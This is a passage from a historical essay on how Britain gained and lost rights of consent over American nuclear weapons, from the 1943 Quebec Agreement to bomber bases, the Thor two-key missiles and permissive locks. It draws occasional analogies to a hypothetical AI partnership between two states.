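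An AI partnership faces the same risk. If Arden's parliament bans the transfer of model weights and training methods to foreigners, Brill loses most of what it joined for, even if Arden's ministers want to keep their word. A published agreement with parliamentary approval would make a ban less likely, but parliament could still change its mind.

### The senators find out

On 12 May 1947 officials told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the Quebec Agreement, but not about the November 1945 papers. The members were furious that a foreign government had a veto over the American bomb, and Truman came under heavy pressure to drop the consent clause.

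By November Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, was discussing how to do it with two of the most important Republicans on the subject, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that the senators had known for some time of an agreement that "bound the United States" not to use the bomb without the consent of Britain and Canada. James Forrestal or the senators had this slightly wrong, since Canada had not signed at Quebec and had no veto. But nobody at the meeting suggested that the rule had softened to consultation in 1945.

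Lovett explained that the clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. He then set out three aims. The United States should scrap the clause and remove from the record any other arrangements it found embarrassing. Britain, which had 3,250 tons of uranium, should ship most of it to Canada for storage or, if possible, for American use. All three countries should look hard for more ore, with Britain keeping only what it needed for industry.

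### Uranium

The second aim shows that Britain's bargaining position was much stronger than in July 1945, when the Americans owned everything that mattered. A bomb programme needs uranium ore, and Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, calculated that the countries in the joint buying trust controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. The best ore came from the Belgian Congo, under contracts that gave Britain and the United States equal obligations. South Africa, then within the British Empire, had 60% of the large, lower-grade deposits that could be developed soon.

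During the war Britain had let the United States take all the Congo ore, because Britain had no plants that could use it. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new supplies equally for the time being. Britain had not yet built its reactors, so its half piled up while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain, which still had no bomb, held a stockpile of ore that the United States badly wanted.

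The Americans also had leverage, because Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, and Britain needed the money. Vandenberg asked Lovett whether he could say that America would get strategic materials, among other things, in return for its aid. He also asked whether the United States could pay for such materials only while Britain kept repaying its loans. Lovett called this "a most interesting suggestion". A note added to Forrestal's memorandum on 17 November records that Vandenberg was satisfied with Lovett's plan, but would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to England if the plan's objectives were not met.

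This is good evidence that the American negotiators were under pressure, but weaker evidence that they passed that pressure on to the British. The threat was conditional, Vandenberg made it to other Americans, and Forrestal did not record any decision to put it to the British. British ministers could still work out for themselves how an angry Senate might treat an aid bill.

### The minute of 7 January 1948

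Two weeks after the talks ended, Lovett told the Joint Committee that the British negotiators had arrived in Washington under Cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. By his account, the Americans changed British minds by describing the state of their bomb programme frankly and making it clear that nobody in the Western world could feel secure if a lack of ore held it back. Halfway through the talks, the British went home to report this to their superiors, and they came back ready to agree. The Canadians sat on the British side of the table, but the Americans knew that they had argued for the American case in London.

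*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) mentions neither Marshall aid nor any British resistance over the clause on use. Lovett described the reluctance over uranium at some length, so he would probably also have reported overcoming a British fight to keep the veto. The British seem to have given it up fairly easily.

The outcome was the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, an interim arrangement that superseded the Quebec Agreement and that the three countries recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. The committee remained in place to allocate raw materials, supervise the joint buying agency and consider general questions of cooperation. The three countries would exchange information in areas the committee agreed on, as far as their laws allowed. No new rule on use replaced the old one, so Britain had no right even to be consulted. Attlee therefore had no clause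 to cite when he sought assurances about the bomb from Truman in December 1950.

In April 1946 the British proposed an interim arrangement, to be recorded in the committee's minutes and to last while the UN discussed international control. The Americans said that Article 102 ruled it out. In January 1948 they adopted an interim arrangement that was also recorded in the minutes, to last until there was a convention on international control, and they classified it top secret. Lovett told the Joint Committee that his lawyers saw no need for Senate approval and that "this device seems to suit our book". The law had not changed since 1946, when the proposed minute would have committed the United States to give Britain information. The new arrangement released the United States from a promise and brought it uranium, which strongly suggests that the earlier legal objection had been at least partly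 one of convenience.

Lovett also told the committee that the State Department had especially wanted to remove clauses that "appeared to bind this country to consult" Britain before using the bomb. The State Department's historians note in a footnote that the 1943 agreement required consent. Lovett may have misspoken, chosen the milder word for a sensitive audience, or been thinking of the abandoned text of November 1945. Even so, his wording may reflect American attitudes. If American officials also objected to an obligation merely to consult, Britain could not have saved the clause by offering to weaken it.

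### What Britain got

The United States got all the Congo's production for two years. It also got 250 tons of ore that had been bound for Britain and as much of the British stockpile as American plants needed. Britain kept roughly enough to run its current projects.

In return, Britain got some information. The committee agreed on nine areas of exchange, but Lovett assured Congress that the pattern was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. Each exchange was judged by how far it promoted American national security. Arneson conceded years later that in practice the United States had been more restrictive than the British would have liked, and blamed the McMahon Act.

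Britain was also free of the article that had let the President decide its share of any commercial advantages. The 1943 consent clause had bound both countries, and both vetoes ended on the same day. If the clause had survived, Britain would have needed American consent to use the bomb it had just decided to build, a restriction that would have started to matter within a few years.

In 1948 the United States needed ore that Britain held, which gave Britain more leverage than it had in 1945. Britain might have used the ore to insist at least on consultation, but it used that leverage for other things. Ore was also a poor means of securing a permanent right, because once the Americans had secured other supplies or learned to use less, Britain would have had no leverage left to defend the clause. A partner that supplies chips or electricity to a joint AI project would be in a somewhat better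 position, because a model consumes both every day that it runs. It would still have to decide to use its leverage for a veto.

### The argument in Parliament

The British public knew nothing of this. In October 1949 a member of Parliament asked what agreements existed with Canada and the United States on the use and development of the atomic bomb. The minister replied that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements" but by arrangements the Combined Policy Committee made from time to time (Hansard, 1949). This was accurate, but he did not mention that Britain had held a veto until recently.

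Churchill revealed the clause on 5 April 1954. A month earlier the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and fallout had struck the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Labour politicians were attacking Churchill, who was prime minister again, for failing to demand full information from the Americans. Attlee opened the debate by soberly urging talks with Moscow and Washington. Churchill replied that Britain had no agreement entitling it to "any form of joint authority", and blamed Labour for this. With President Eisenhower's permission, he read out the Quebec Agreement and had copies made available to members in the Vote Office.

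In a Commons exchange recorded in Hansard, Churchill accused the Labour government of abandoning its claim to be consulted and informed as an equal. "We did not abandon anything," Attlee answered. He said his government had made the claim and the Truman administration had been ready to honour it, but the McMahon Act had prevented the administration from sharing the information.

Attlee and Churchill were arguing about different parts of the agreement. Attlee's defence is sound on information, but it doesn't explain the loss of the veto, which the McMahon Act had not affected and which his own government gave up in January 1948. On that point Churchill was right. He was less convincing when he claimed that Labour had traded military control for commercial rights. Attlee denied any such bargain, and eight days later Churchill told the House that the commercial article had never stopped Britain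 from developing atomic industry with its own resources. If so, Labour had gained very little by removing it.

Churchill also blamed Attlee for not making sure that Congress knew of the agreement before it passed the McMahon Act. Churchill had shown the text to Senator McMahon in 1952, and McMahon had told him that there would have been no Act if the senators had seen it. McMahon later said publicly that the wartime agreements had not been disclosed to his committee. Attlee retorted that he had no reason to suspect the American government of withholding information from its own supporters. Herbert Morrison, a Labour colleague, asked whether Attlee's government should have bypassed the Americans and published Churchill's secret.

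The events of May 1947 cast doubt on McMahon's generous remark. When the Joint Committee learned of the agreement, its members demanded an end to the British veto and did not offer to restore the exchange of information. Disclosure in 1946 might have saved some of the cooperation, but it might also have led to the attack on the clause a year earlier.

Three days after the debate, Tony Benn, a Labour MP, asked whether the agreement had covered the hydrogen bomb. Churchill said that if it had still been in force when the hydrogen bomb became a reality in 1952, he would have regarded it as applying, because the hydrogen bomb was "the child and successor of the atom bomb", according to Hansard. Benn pointed out that the White House and Truman had both said the opposite. The 1943 text referred only to "this agency", and nobody had settled whether that included later weapons. A consent clause for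 an AI system would face this question much sooner, since a successor model might be ready within months.

The Conservatives kept asking whether Britain had given up its veto in return for American aid. On 27 April a member asked whether *The Vandenberg Papers* was right that surrendering the veto had been a condition of Marshall aid. According to Hansard, Churchill replied that he had not noticed any reference to that book in the questions on the paper. He had offered to seek permission to publish the 1948 agreement if Labour wanted it, but Labour did not ask. On 4 May Lieutenant-Colonel Bromley-Davenport asked whether Britain had given up its veto, so that "our finger is no longer on the safety catch", and whether it had done so in return for American aid. Hansard records Churchill saying that there had been so much barracking that he could not gather the full import of the question.

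## American bombers in Britain: consultation and joint decision since 1950

American B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bomb on Japan, began landing in East Anglia six months after Britain gave up its veto over the bomb. The Soviet Union had just blockaded Berlin, and two squadrons were due to stay for thirty days, but the Americans never left. They had the bombs, the aircraft and the crews, though Britain owned the airfields. It won a promise about the use of the airfields that it could not get about the bomb itself.

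### A visit without terms

Arthur Henderson, the Secretary of State for Air, told Parliament in July 1948 that the bombers had come to Britain under "informal and longstanding arrangements between two air forces", not under a treaty. One of these was a 1946 understanding that let the Americans deploy certain forces in Britain in an emergency, according to Duke's 1985 Oxford thesis, *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*. The two governments had never formally agreed on the bombers' purpose.

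Two worries came up at a ministerial meeting in March 1950: how Britain could end the arrangement, and what would happen if the Americans flew combat missions from British airfields before Britain was at war. The Ambassador's Agreement of April 1950, named after the American ambassador Lewis Douglas, dealt only with the first. It made the airfields available for as long as both governments thought it desirable, so Britain could ask the bombers to leave. But it did not mention consultation about operations, and asking the bombers to leave would be too slow a way to stop an imminent raid.

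British officials considered raising the question of atomic missions with Washington, but feared that a letter "might cause suspicion and offence". Ministers decided to leave things as they were. They reasoned that the issue could hardly arise unless British and American policy had diverged so far that Britain would have to reconsider the bases anyway. This reasoning made some sense for a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but much less for a war in Asia that Britain might want to keep small.

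By July 1950 the Americans had three bomber groups in Britain, with about 180 aircraft and 10,000 air force personnel. That month Truman agreed to store the non-nuclear parts of atomic bombs there, so that only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic in a crisis.

Britain's bargaining position was very strong. Thomas Finletter, the US Air Force Secretary, wrote on 7 July that the United States depended "almost entirely" on British bases to launch its atomic counterattack. He had no real doubt that Britain would join a war, but he worried about when, because the attack could not wait "while the British Cabinet is debating about things". Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had an alternative plan to use North Africa and the Azores, but the military rejected it because the bases there were inadequate. The B-36 could reach the Soviet Union from America, but it made up less than a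 tenth of the striking force.

Attlee's government had already granted the airfields in April without asking for a say over their use. It wanted American protection and was afraid of seeming to doubt the United States.

### What Truman told Attlee

On 30 November 1950, after China had intervened in the Korean War, Truman told reporters that he would use "every weapon that we have". When one of them asked whether this meant the atomic bomb was under active consideration, he said that its use always had been. The White House explained later that day that only the President could authorise the bomb and that he had not done so. Within 24 hours more than a hundred British MPs had signed a complaint to Attlee, who announced that he would go to Washington. His Cabinet did not want to leave such a decision to the American government alone, and agreed that he should try to settle who was responsible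 for it.

The State Department expected him to ask for consultation and probably for a right of agreement. Its position paper advised Truman to stress that he was reluctant to use the bomb and hoped to coordinate with the British, but to make no commitment that restricted American action.

Truman did not stick to this. On 7 December he spoke privately with Attlee, then told a meeting in the Cabinet Room what he had said. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted that the President called the two governments partners in the matter and said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down". Jessup, an ambassador at large, left the exchange out of the official account and made only one copy of his note.

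Secretary of State Dean Acheson recalled in his memoirs that Attlee came out of Truman's study proposing that the communiqué should promise prior consultation. "We were horrified," Acheson wrote. Shortly after noon on 8 December, Truman left the last meeting to discuss the wording with Acheson, Lovett and a few others. Lovett, who had helped to end the Quebec clause, reminded them how strongly Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to it. Congress would have seen a new promise to Britain as a revival of the old one. Acheson thought that under the Constitution no agreement could limit the President's power to authorise use of the bomb, and he feared that there might be no time to consult.

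Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic energy, drafted two replacement sentences. Truman approved them, and Acheson got the consent of Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador. In the communiqué, Truman said he hoped world conditions would never call for the bomb. He expressed a "desire" to keep Attlee "at all times informed" of anything that could change the situation.

### How far "inform" falls short of "consult"

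A duty to consult would have required Truman to tell Attlee of any plan to use the bomb while he could still change his mind. The communiqué did not promise this, and it described even keeping Attlee informed as only a "desire". Truman could have told Attlee that the front in Korea was collapsing, said nothing about the bomb, and used it the next day without contradicting the text.

A false alarm on the last morning of the visit illustrates the difference. Lovett called Acheson from the Pentagon to say that radar showed what looked like incoming aircraft. "Tell Attlee about it, but don't suggest any course of action," Acheson advised, according to his aide Lucius Battle, whom Duke interviewed. The radar had picked up geese crossing Canada, so there was no need to tell Attlee.

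The two governments then argued about the minutes. The British had recorded Truman's spoken promise, and the Americans wanted the passage deleted because, they said, the President had since "corrected" himself. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

Attlee had meanwhile told his Cabinet that Truman regarded the bomb as in a sense the joint possession of the United States, Britain and Canada. He said the President would not use it without prior consultation except in an extreme emergency, such as an atomic attack on America. Two days later he told the Commons that the assurances were "perfectly satisfactory". Canada, which Attlee had wanted the Americans to consult too, became involved in the dispute over the two verbs. University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions* treats the blurring of the two as deliberate,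 and Battle also suspected that the leaders had left the matter "deliberately fuzzy".

Acheson gave a different account shortly before he died. He said that Attlee had got Truman to promise not to use the bomb without British agreement, and that "we had to unachieve that", though the Americans had been perfectly willing to talk about consultation. Jessup's note is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and in it Truman promises only to consult. But when the British asked again in September 1951, Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, told them that the United States could make no commitment, "even if it were only on the problem of consultation".

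Truman's promise to consult Britain lapsed when he left office. In March 1953 Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, asked the new administration for the same private assurance. He did not want publicity or a veto. Arneson replied that Truman's promises had been personal and had never bound the government, according to a record of the meeting in the National Security Archive's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953). Eisenhower then refused to make a similar promise. He thought a binding promise to consult in all circumstances would be "treasonous", and he saw no reason to treat the atomic bomb differently from other weapons.

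### The promise about the airfields

During 1951 British ministers pressed for consultation before the Americans used the bomb anywhere, and for control over what the Americans did from British airfields. They got that control with surprisingly little trouble.

In September Herbert Morrison, then Foreign Secretary, told Acheson it would be very bad if the British learned only after a bomb had dropped that the Americans had used bases in Britain. According to Jessup's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson saw "no difficulty" about prior consultation when those bases were involved. He treated action from elsewhere differently, because if anyone asked the President whether he had an agreement forbidding him to use the bomb in any circumstances, the answer had to be no.

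Officials met a few days later to discuss the details. Franks explained that the British had looked for a written record of the original understanding on the bases and found only a note of a conversation between Douglas and Ernest Bevin, Morrison's predecessor. H. Freeman Matthews of the State Department said that the United States would obviously need prior consultation "and agreement" to use the bases for military operations, because British sovereignty was involved. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed, saying that the United States did not intend to use anybody's territory without their consent, at least in the initial stages of a war.

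The same Americans would not change their position on the bomb in general. Nitze's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he would accept regular talks only if the United States gave up none of its sovereignty, the talks committed nobody to anything, and there was no commitment to hold them. He offered only a present intention to talk.

On the same afternoon, the Americans accepted a clause requiring British consent to use the airfields but refused one requiring even consultation before using the bomb. They did so because the airfield clause recognised Britain's existing right to decide what foreign forces do on its territory, while a clause on the bomb would have given Britain a new right over an American weapon.

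Franks drafted a formula in October, and the American National Security Council agreed that it could be used if required. Churchill, who had just returned to office, gave a version of it to the Commons on 6 December. In January he went to Washington hoping for more, and asked the Americans to consult Britain before starting a general war and to issue an ultimatum before any atomic attack. Truman said that allies should be consulted first, but he would not bind himself.

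In the communiqué of 9 January 1952, the two governments reaffirmed that any use of the airfields "in an emergency" would be "a matter for joint decision", which they would take according to how things stood at that moment (Truman Library, 1952).

Churchill also obtained a briefing on the American plan for an atomic air war, which British officers had been seeking since early 1950. A right of consent meant little without it, because ministers could not judge a mission if they did not know its targets or likely effects. In July 1945 Britain had consented to the bombing of Japan largely without this information.

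### Veto or duty to talk?

On the first reading, "joint decision" means that both governments must agree to the use of the bases, so if Britain refuses, the bombers stay on the ground. British governments have generally read the phrase this way, as a consent clause. In May 1983, with American cruise missiles about to arrive, Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the Prime Minister's agreement, and she called that assurance "categorical".

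On the second reading, the two governments need only talk, and only if circumstances allow. The communiqué did not define an emergency, set a time limit or settle what would happen if the two disagreed. Acheson told a secret congressional hearing that it was not an agreement in the international political sense. Former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Duke in 1984 that there had been "no such intention of a veto". Duke concludes that most American officials took the phrase as a promise to inform more than to consult.

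American papers from the time, however, suggest that the United States did need British consent. A brief for Truman's talks with Churchill advised him to "frankly agree" that the United States could not use the bases in a war without it. A few weeks after the communiqué, James Richards, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had told the world that American planes would not leave British airfields to bomb Russia without British consent. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952), from June of that year, deals with how the President should decide to use atomic weapons. It lists those he might have to approach, including governments "whose consent is required before their bases can be used" for atomic strikes. The passage does not name Britain, but the study quotes the 1952 formula in full.

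These documents are better evidence of what the formula originally meant than interviews given thirty years later, so the veto reading is stronger. But the sceptics may be right about what a president would do with only minutes to decide. Eisenhower said that the United States could not wholly disregard British views in a war that broke out in "normal fashion", but that after another Pearl Harbor "we should then have to act at once".

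Later secret understandings made the nuclear rule more precise. The Murphy–Dean agreement of 1958 was one confirmation of joint decision, according to the National Security Archive. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO would have decided on nuclear war, reports that by 1961 the President and the Prime Minister were to decide together, "speaking personally with each other", before certain forces in Britain used American nuclear weapons. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson extended this rule to forces earmarked for NATO commanders, in order to include Polaris submarines, but it applied only in Britain and British territorial waters. A call between two leaders is a much clearer procedure than anything in the Quebec Agreement, though it works only if both can be reached.

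Nobody ever tested the rule with a nuclear weapon. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces around the world on high alert, including those in Britain, without consulting the British government. Duke takes this as a sign of how Washington interpreted the formula in practice. The alert could have made Britain a target, but it was not clearly a breach, because an alert is not obviously a "use" of the bases. If a clause applies only from launch, the partner that owns the weapons can prepare to use them without consulting the other.

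### Libya, 1986

Ministers have also applied the formula to conventional bombs. On the night of 14 April 1986, American F-111s flew from England to bomb Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin discothèque that had killed American soldiers. Ronald Reagan had asked Thatcher for permission the week before. She first asked about the targets and the legal case, then agreed on the ground of self-defence.

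A month later the MP Dafydd Wigley asked the government to publish the agreement on conventional weapons based in Britain, and the minister referred him to the 1952 communiqué (Hansard, 1986). In February 1987 another MP asked whether the understanding applied equally to conventional and nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1987).

The raid is good evidence that Washington asked, but it gives little indication of what Washington would have done if Thatcher had refused. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, so the crews flew a much longer route around them. Aircraft from American carriers in the Mediterranean attacked other targets that night without needing a British runway.

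### Iran, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities with B-2s that flew from Missouri and back, so it did not need a British base. Early in 2026 Donald Trump was considering a campaign that might last weeks. The island base of Diego Garcia in the British Indian Ocean Territory and RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire would be "extremely helpful" for rearming and maintaining bombers in such a campaign, according to The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role*.

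Lendon reported for CNN in February that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had refused to let the Americans use either base for a pre-emptive attack on Iran, because it could break international law. This was the first clear refusal on record. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February.

The next day Starmer agreed to a narrower request. Reuters (2026) reported that the Americans could use British bases to strike Iranian missiles in depots or launchers, for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". Trump complained that the change of mind "took far too long", according to AJ Bell's *UK's Keir Starmer in row with Donald Trump over Iran strikes decision*.

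Accounts differ on whether the United States needed British consent to use Diego Garcia. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a report in The Times of London that long-standing agreements limited both Fairford and Diego Garcia to operations agreed in advance. The Free Press Journal wrote that the Americans needed specific approval for Fairford but not for Diego Garcia. The two governments' actions fit the first account better. Starmer refused the use of both bases, and Trump complained about Diego Garcia in particular, which would make little sense if he had been free to use it.

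Starmer allowed the Americans to hit only missile sites used in attacks on Britain's allies in the region, and only to protect countries that had not previously been involved in the war. They could not fly from Fairford to defend Israel or their own troops. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could apply these limits in practice. The same launcher might have fired at a Gulf state one day and an American base the next, and pilots would find it hard to spare weapons that threatened their own side.

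Conditional consent is still an improvement on the single approval of July 1945, which covered every target and every bomb. It also survived a change of prime minister. In July Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, continued to allow selected operations, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026). He again approved the strikes as defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

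### What owning the ground was worth

Because Britain had the airfields, it obtained a rule that the United States has mostly observed. American presidents asked to use British bases in 1986 and 2026, and in 2026 the bombers stayed away until Starmer agreed. The Quebec clause lasted less than five years, and Britain never refused consent under it. The 1952 formula has lasted more than seventy years, partly because it required the Americans to give up little, and partly because Britain still had the airfields they wanted at each decision.

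But Britain could refuse only the use of its bases. Its refusal in February 2026 made a long bombing campaign harder but did not stop the war. The rule has never applied to bombers flying from America or another ally's territory, to aircraft on carriers or to submarines on the high seas. In 1950 Finletter was already looking forward to long-range bombers that would free the United States from depending on the British Cabinet.

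For some of these uses Britain had a weaker promise. According to a document in the National Security Archive, the Americans had promised by 1975 to consult Britain generally before using nuclear weapons, and specifically in advance if they used them from British bases or waters. Eden had explained in 1953 that the wider promise mattered because the Soviet Union might respond to an American atomic attack from Turkey by bombing Britain. Franks had gone further in 1951, agreeing with the Americans that the problem of controlling Britain's own bases was "essentially illusory" compared with the question of whether there would be a war at all.

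Britain had some influence, but more because it was an ally than because of any clause in an agreement. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds that in the early 1950s the Americans were determined to decide alone but knew they would need allied support in a general war, which gave British views some power to restrain them.

Britain's refusal led Trump to withdraw his support for Starmer's deal to hand the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius, according to a Times report cited by the radio station Vibe 107.6. Britain's consent, in turn, brought a threat from Iran. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that American bombers had attacked from Fairford and that any base used in this way was a legitimate target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Armed forces ready to defend country after Iran threatens bases, UK says*. By October American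 outposts from Jordan to Britain were increasingly vulnerable to attack, according to Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War*.

Suppose Arden owns the weights of an AI model but runs part of the service from a data centre in Brill. Brill would be in roughly Britain's position. It could forbid some uses on its own soil and make Arden's operations more difficult, but Arden could copy the weights to another site far faster than an air force can build a runway. Brill's refusal would therefore constrain Arden only while spare compute was scarce elsewhere. Brill would also find it harder than Britain to check that its conditions were being met. Anyone outside the fence at Fairford can see a bomber take off, but Brill could not tell by looking at a data centre whether the chips inside were finding vulnerabilities in Brill's own networks or in someone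 else's.

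## Thor missiles and the two-key system, 1958–1963

The 1952 formula gave Britain a say over the use of its airfields, but the bombers, bombs and crews on them were all American. Britain got a firmer say with Thor, an American nuclear missile that the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated between 1959 and 1963. Under Thor's two-key system, a nuclear launch required a British officer and an American officer each to turn a separate key.

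### A missile with two owners

Thor had a range of 1,500 miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America. In March 1957, Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the new British prime minister, agreed in principle to put it in Britain. Both wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Americans became much keener to get missiles into Europe quickly. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, thought that "with luck and judgement" Britain could turn this to its advantage.

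Labour MPs were attacking the government for having too little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) quotes an American diplomatic report that the government wanted a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The word "appear" may have been the diplomat's, but ministers probably wanted a key partly to reassure the public.

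Negotiators first set out a two-key procedure in a draft of January 1958, and the two governments concluded the agreement on 22 February. These were the main terms, according to the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958):

- The United States would supply "an agreed number" of missiles. The text gave no figure, but the number was 60.
- Britain would provide the sites, and would own the missiles as soon as it could man and operate them.
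- The crews would be British, with American training.
- The nuclear warheads would remain in "full United States ownership, custody and control", as American law required.
- The decision to launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".
- The agreement would run for at least five years, after which either government could end it at six months' notice.

Neither country was the sole host partner, since Britain held the missiles and the United States held the warheads.

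The Americans had proposed a joint decision on "operational use" of the missiles. Macmillan asked for "the decision to launch" instead, and Eisenhower accepted. Macmillan's wording is more precise but also narrower, because it leaves each side free to get the missiles ready without asking the other.

Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, told the Commons that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" by governments, not military commanders, according to Hansard (1958). He put Britain's capital costs at about £10 million. George Brown, for Labour, objected that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers, and asked whether Britain would make its own warheads for the missiles. Sandys said it had no such plans.

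Three days later an American officer, Colonel Zinc, announced that he would have "full operational control of rockets and rocket bases in Britain". The Pentagon quickly explained that he was responsible only for training, as Duke recounts.

### What each key did

The RAF put three Thor missiles at each of four main bases and sixteen smaller sites in eastern England. Each warhead was about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

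A launch needed orders from both countries. The British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command to the squadron, and the American order went from Strategic Air Command through its division in Britain. The countdown took about 15 minutes, and the officers turned their keys only at the end, after receiving authenticated codes. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead.

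The British officer could keep the missile on the ground by withholding his key, and the American officer could keep the warhead from exploding by withholding his. Neither could carry out a nuclear attack alone or make the other turn his key. London and Paris newspapers printed a photograph of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, next to one of the switch they fitted, which was marked "War" and "Peace". Time reported that the purpose was to reassure people.

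The keys controlled only the last step before use, so an American with a key could not stop Britain from raising the missiles' readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness. He apparently did this without consulting the Americans, although their officers in Britain would have known. The change was small because most of the force was already close to readiness, but the Soviet Union might have seen it as preparation for war. Britain was likewise unable to stop the American alert of 1973.

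### Did Britain have a real veto?

The two-key system gave Britain a working veto over these 60 Thor missiles. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden it, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch. The Americans would have had to seize a site from the RAF and run it themselves to fire a missile against British wishes.

The American veto is much more doubtful. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in every Thor. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that devising ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", though apparently the aim was to find weaknesses. In a 1974 letter to The Times, which Duke cites, a retired RAF officer said that a British officer had used a screwdriver in a simulated launch when the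 American failed to turn up with his key.

The letter is fairly weak evidence because its author was recalling an exercise many years later. The accidental arming is stronger evidence because it led to repairs across the whole force. Nobody has suggested that an RAF crew ever meant to fire without American consent.

The American veto was much stronger in the first plans, which kept the warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Making Thor ready would have taken 57 hours with warheads from a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with warheads from the main bases. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the missiles would have been nearly useless. A decision in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently cut the time to 15 minutes.

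Before then, a British crew would have needed an American to hand over a warhead, but afterwards the warhead was already on a British missile. That month, Christian Herter, the American Secretary of State, received a letter warning that the "only real control" left was possession of one of the firing keys. The letter added that, by the same reasoning, the ally with the other key could also claim exclusive custody.

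Britain's physical veto over Thor was strong, but it gave Britain very little influence over whether there would be a nuclear war. By 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, so it could have fought without Thor. On 26 October, at the height of the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic. Caccia, by then the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors for a time if that would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face, but Kennedy was not interested, at least at that stage.

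The British had already decided to give up the Thors. The missiles stood above ground at fixed sites, where a Soviet attack could easily destroy them, and Peter Thorneycroft, the Minister of Defence, thought they were not worth the money and manpower. Britain no longer held a key after the last Thors left their sites in August 1963.

### American custody in name only

American warheads had to be on allied weapons, such as the Thor missiles, to be useful at short notice, but American law required the warheads to stay in American custody until hostilities began.

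Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the executive was evading the law. In late 1960 a subcommittee under Chet Holifield inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. According to a State Department appraisal in the National Security Archive, the committee regarded American custody as "fictional" and thought the allies in fact shared possession and control. It trusted Britain far more than the other allies but still criticised Thor's two-key control.

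Aircraft raised the same difficulty. Early in 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed putting American warheads on Genie, an air-to-air rocket that British fighters would carry. The appraisal calls this the most far-reaching departure yet from American custody, and strong opposition in the committee stalled it. According to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper report on Papers Past, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked Kennedy in late 1961 whether he realised "that a Belgian pilot could start World War III". The story came from unnamed sources four years later, so the wording may not be exact, but the committee had the same worry.

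The subcommittee listed six options, ranging from complete American possession to giving weapons to individual allies. One was to store warheads apart from missiles and aircraft again, which would have restored real custody but made the weapons slower to use. Another was to admit that possession was joint. The Eisenhower administration had refused to seek a law allowing this, because it would limit American freedom of action.

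In 1960 the committee had also asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into electronic locks, and the subcommittee recommended the locks after its tour. The device, called a permissive link, was a combination lock that had to be opened before the warhead could fire. The American custodians would receive the combination only "at the moment firing was authorized", according to a document in the National Security Archive.

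In the spring of 1962, Kennedy decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Five weeks after officials briefed the committee on the decision, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

The combination locks, which were never fitted to Thor, let the Americans leave the combination with the authorities until it was needed, without slowing the weapon down much. A key had to be on the site, where somebody could steal it or get round it.

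Pender, an American official, pointed out that a lock could "not preclude seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon", though it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one (quoted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, 2020). The locks stopped an ally from firing without American permission, but an ally that did not hold a combination could not use them to stop the Americans from firing.

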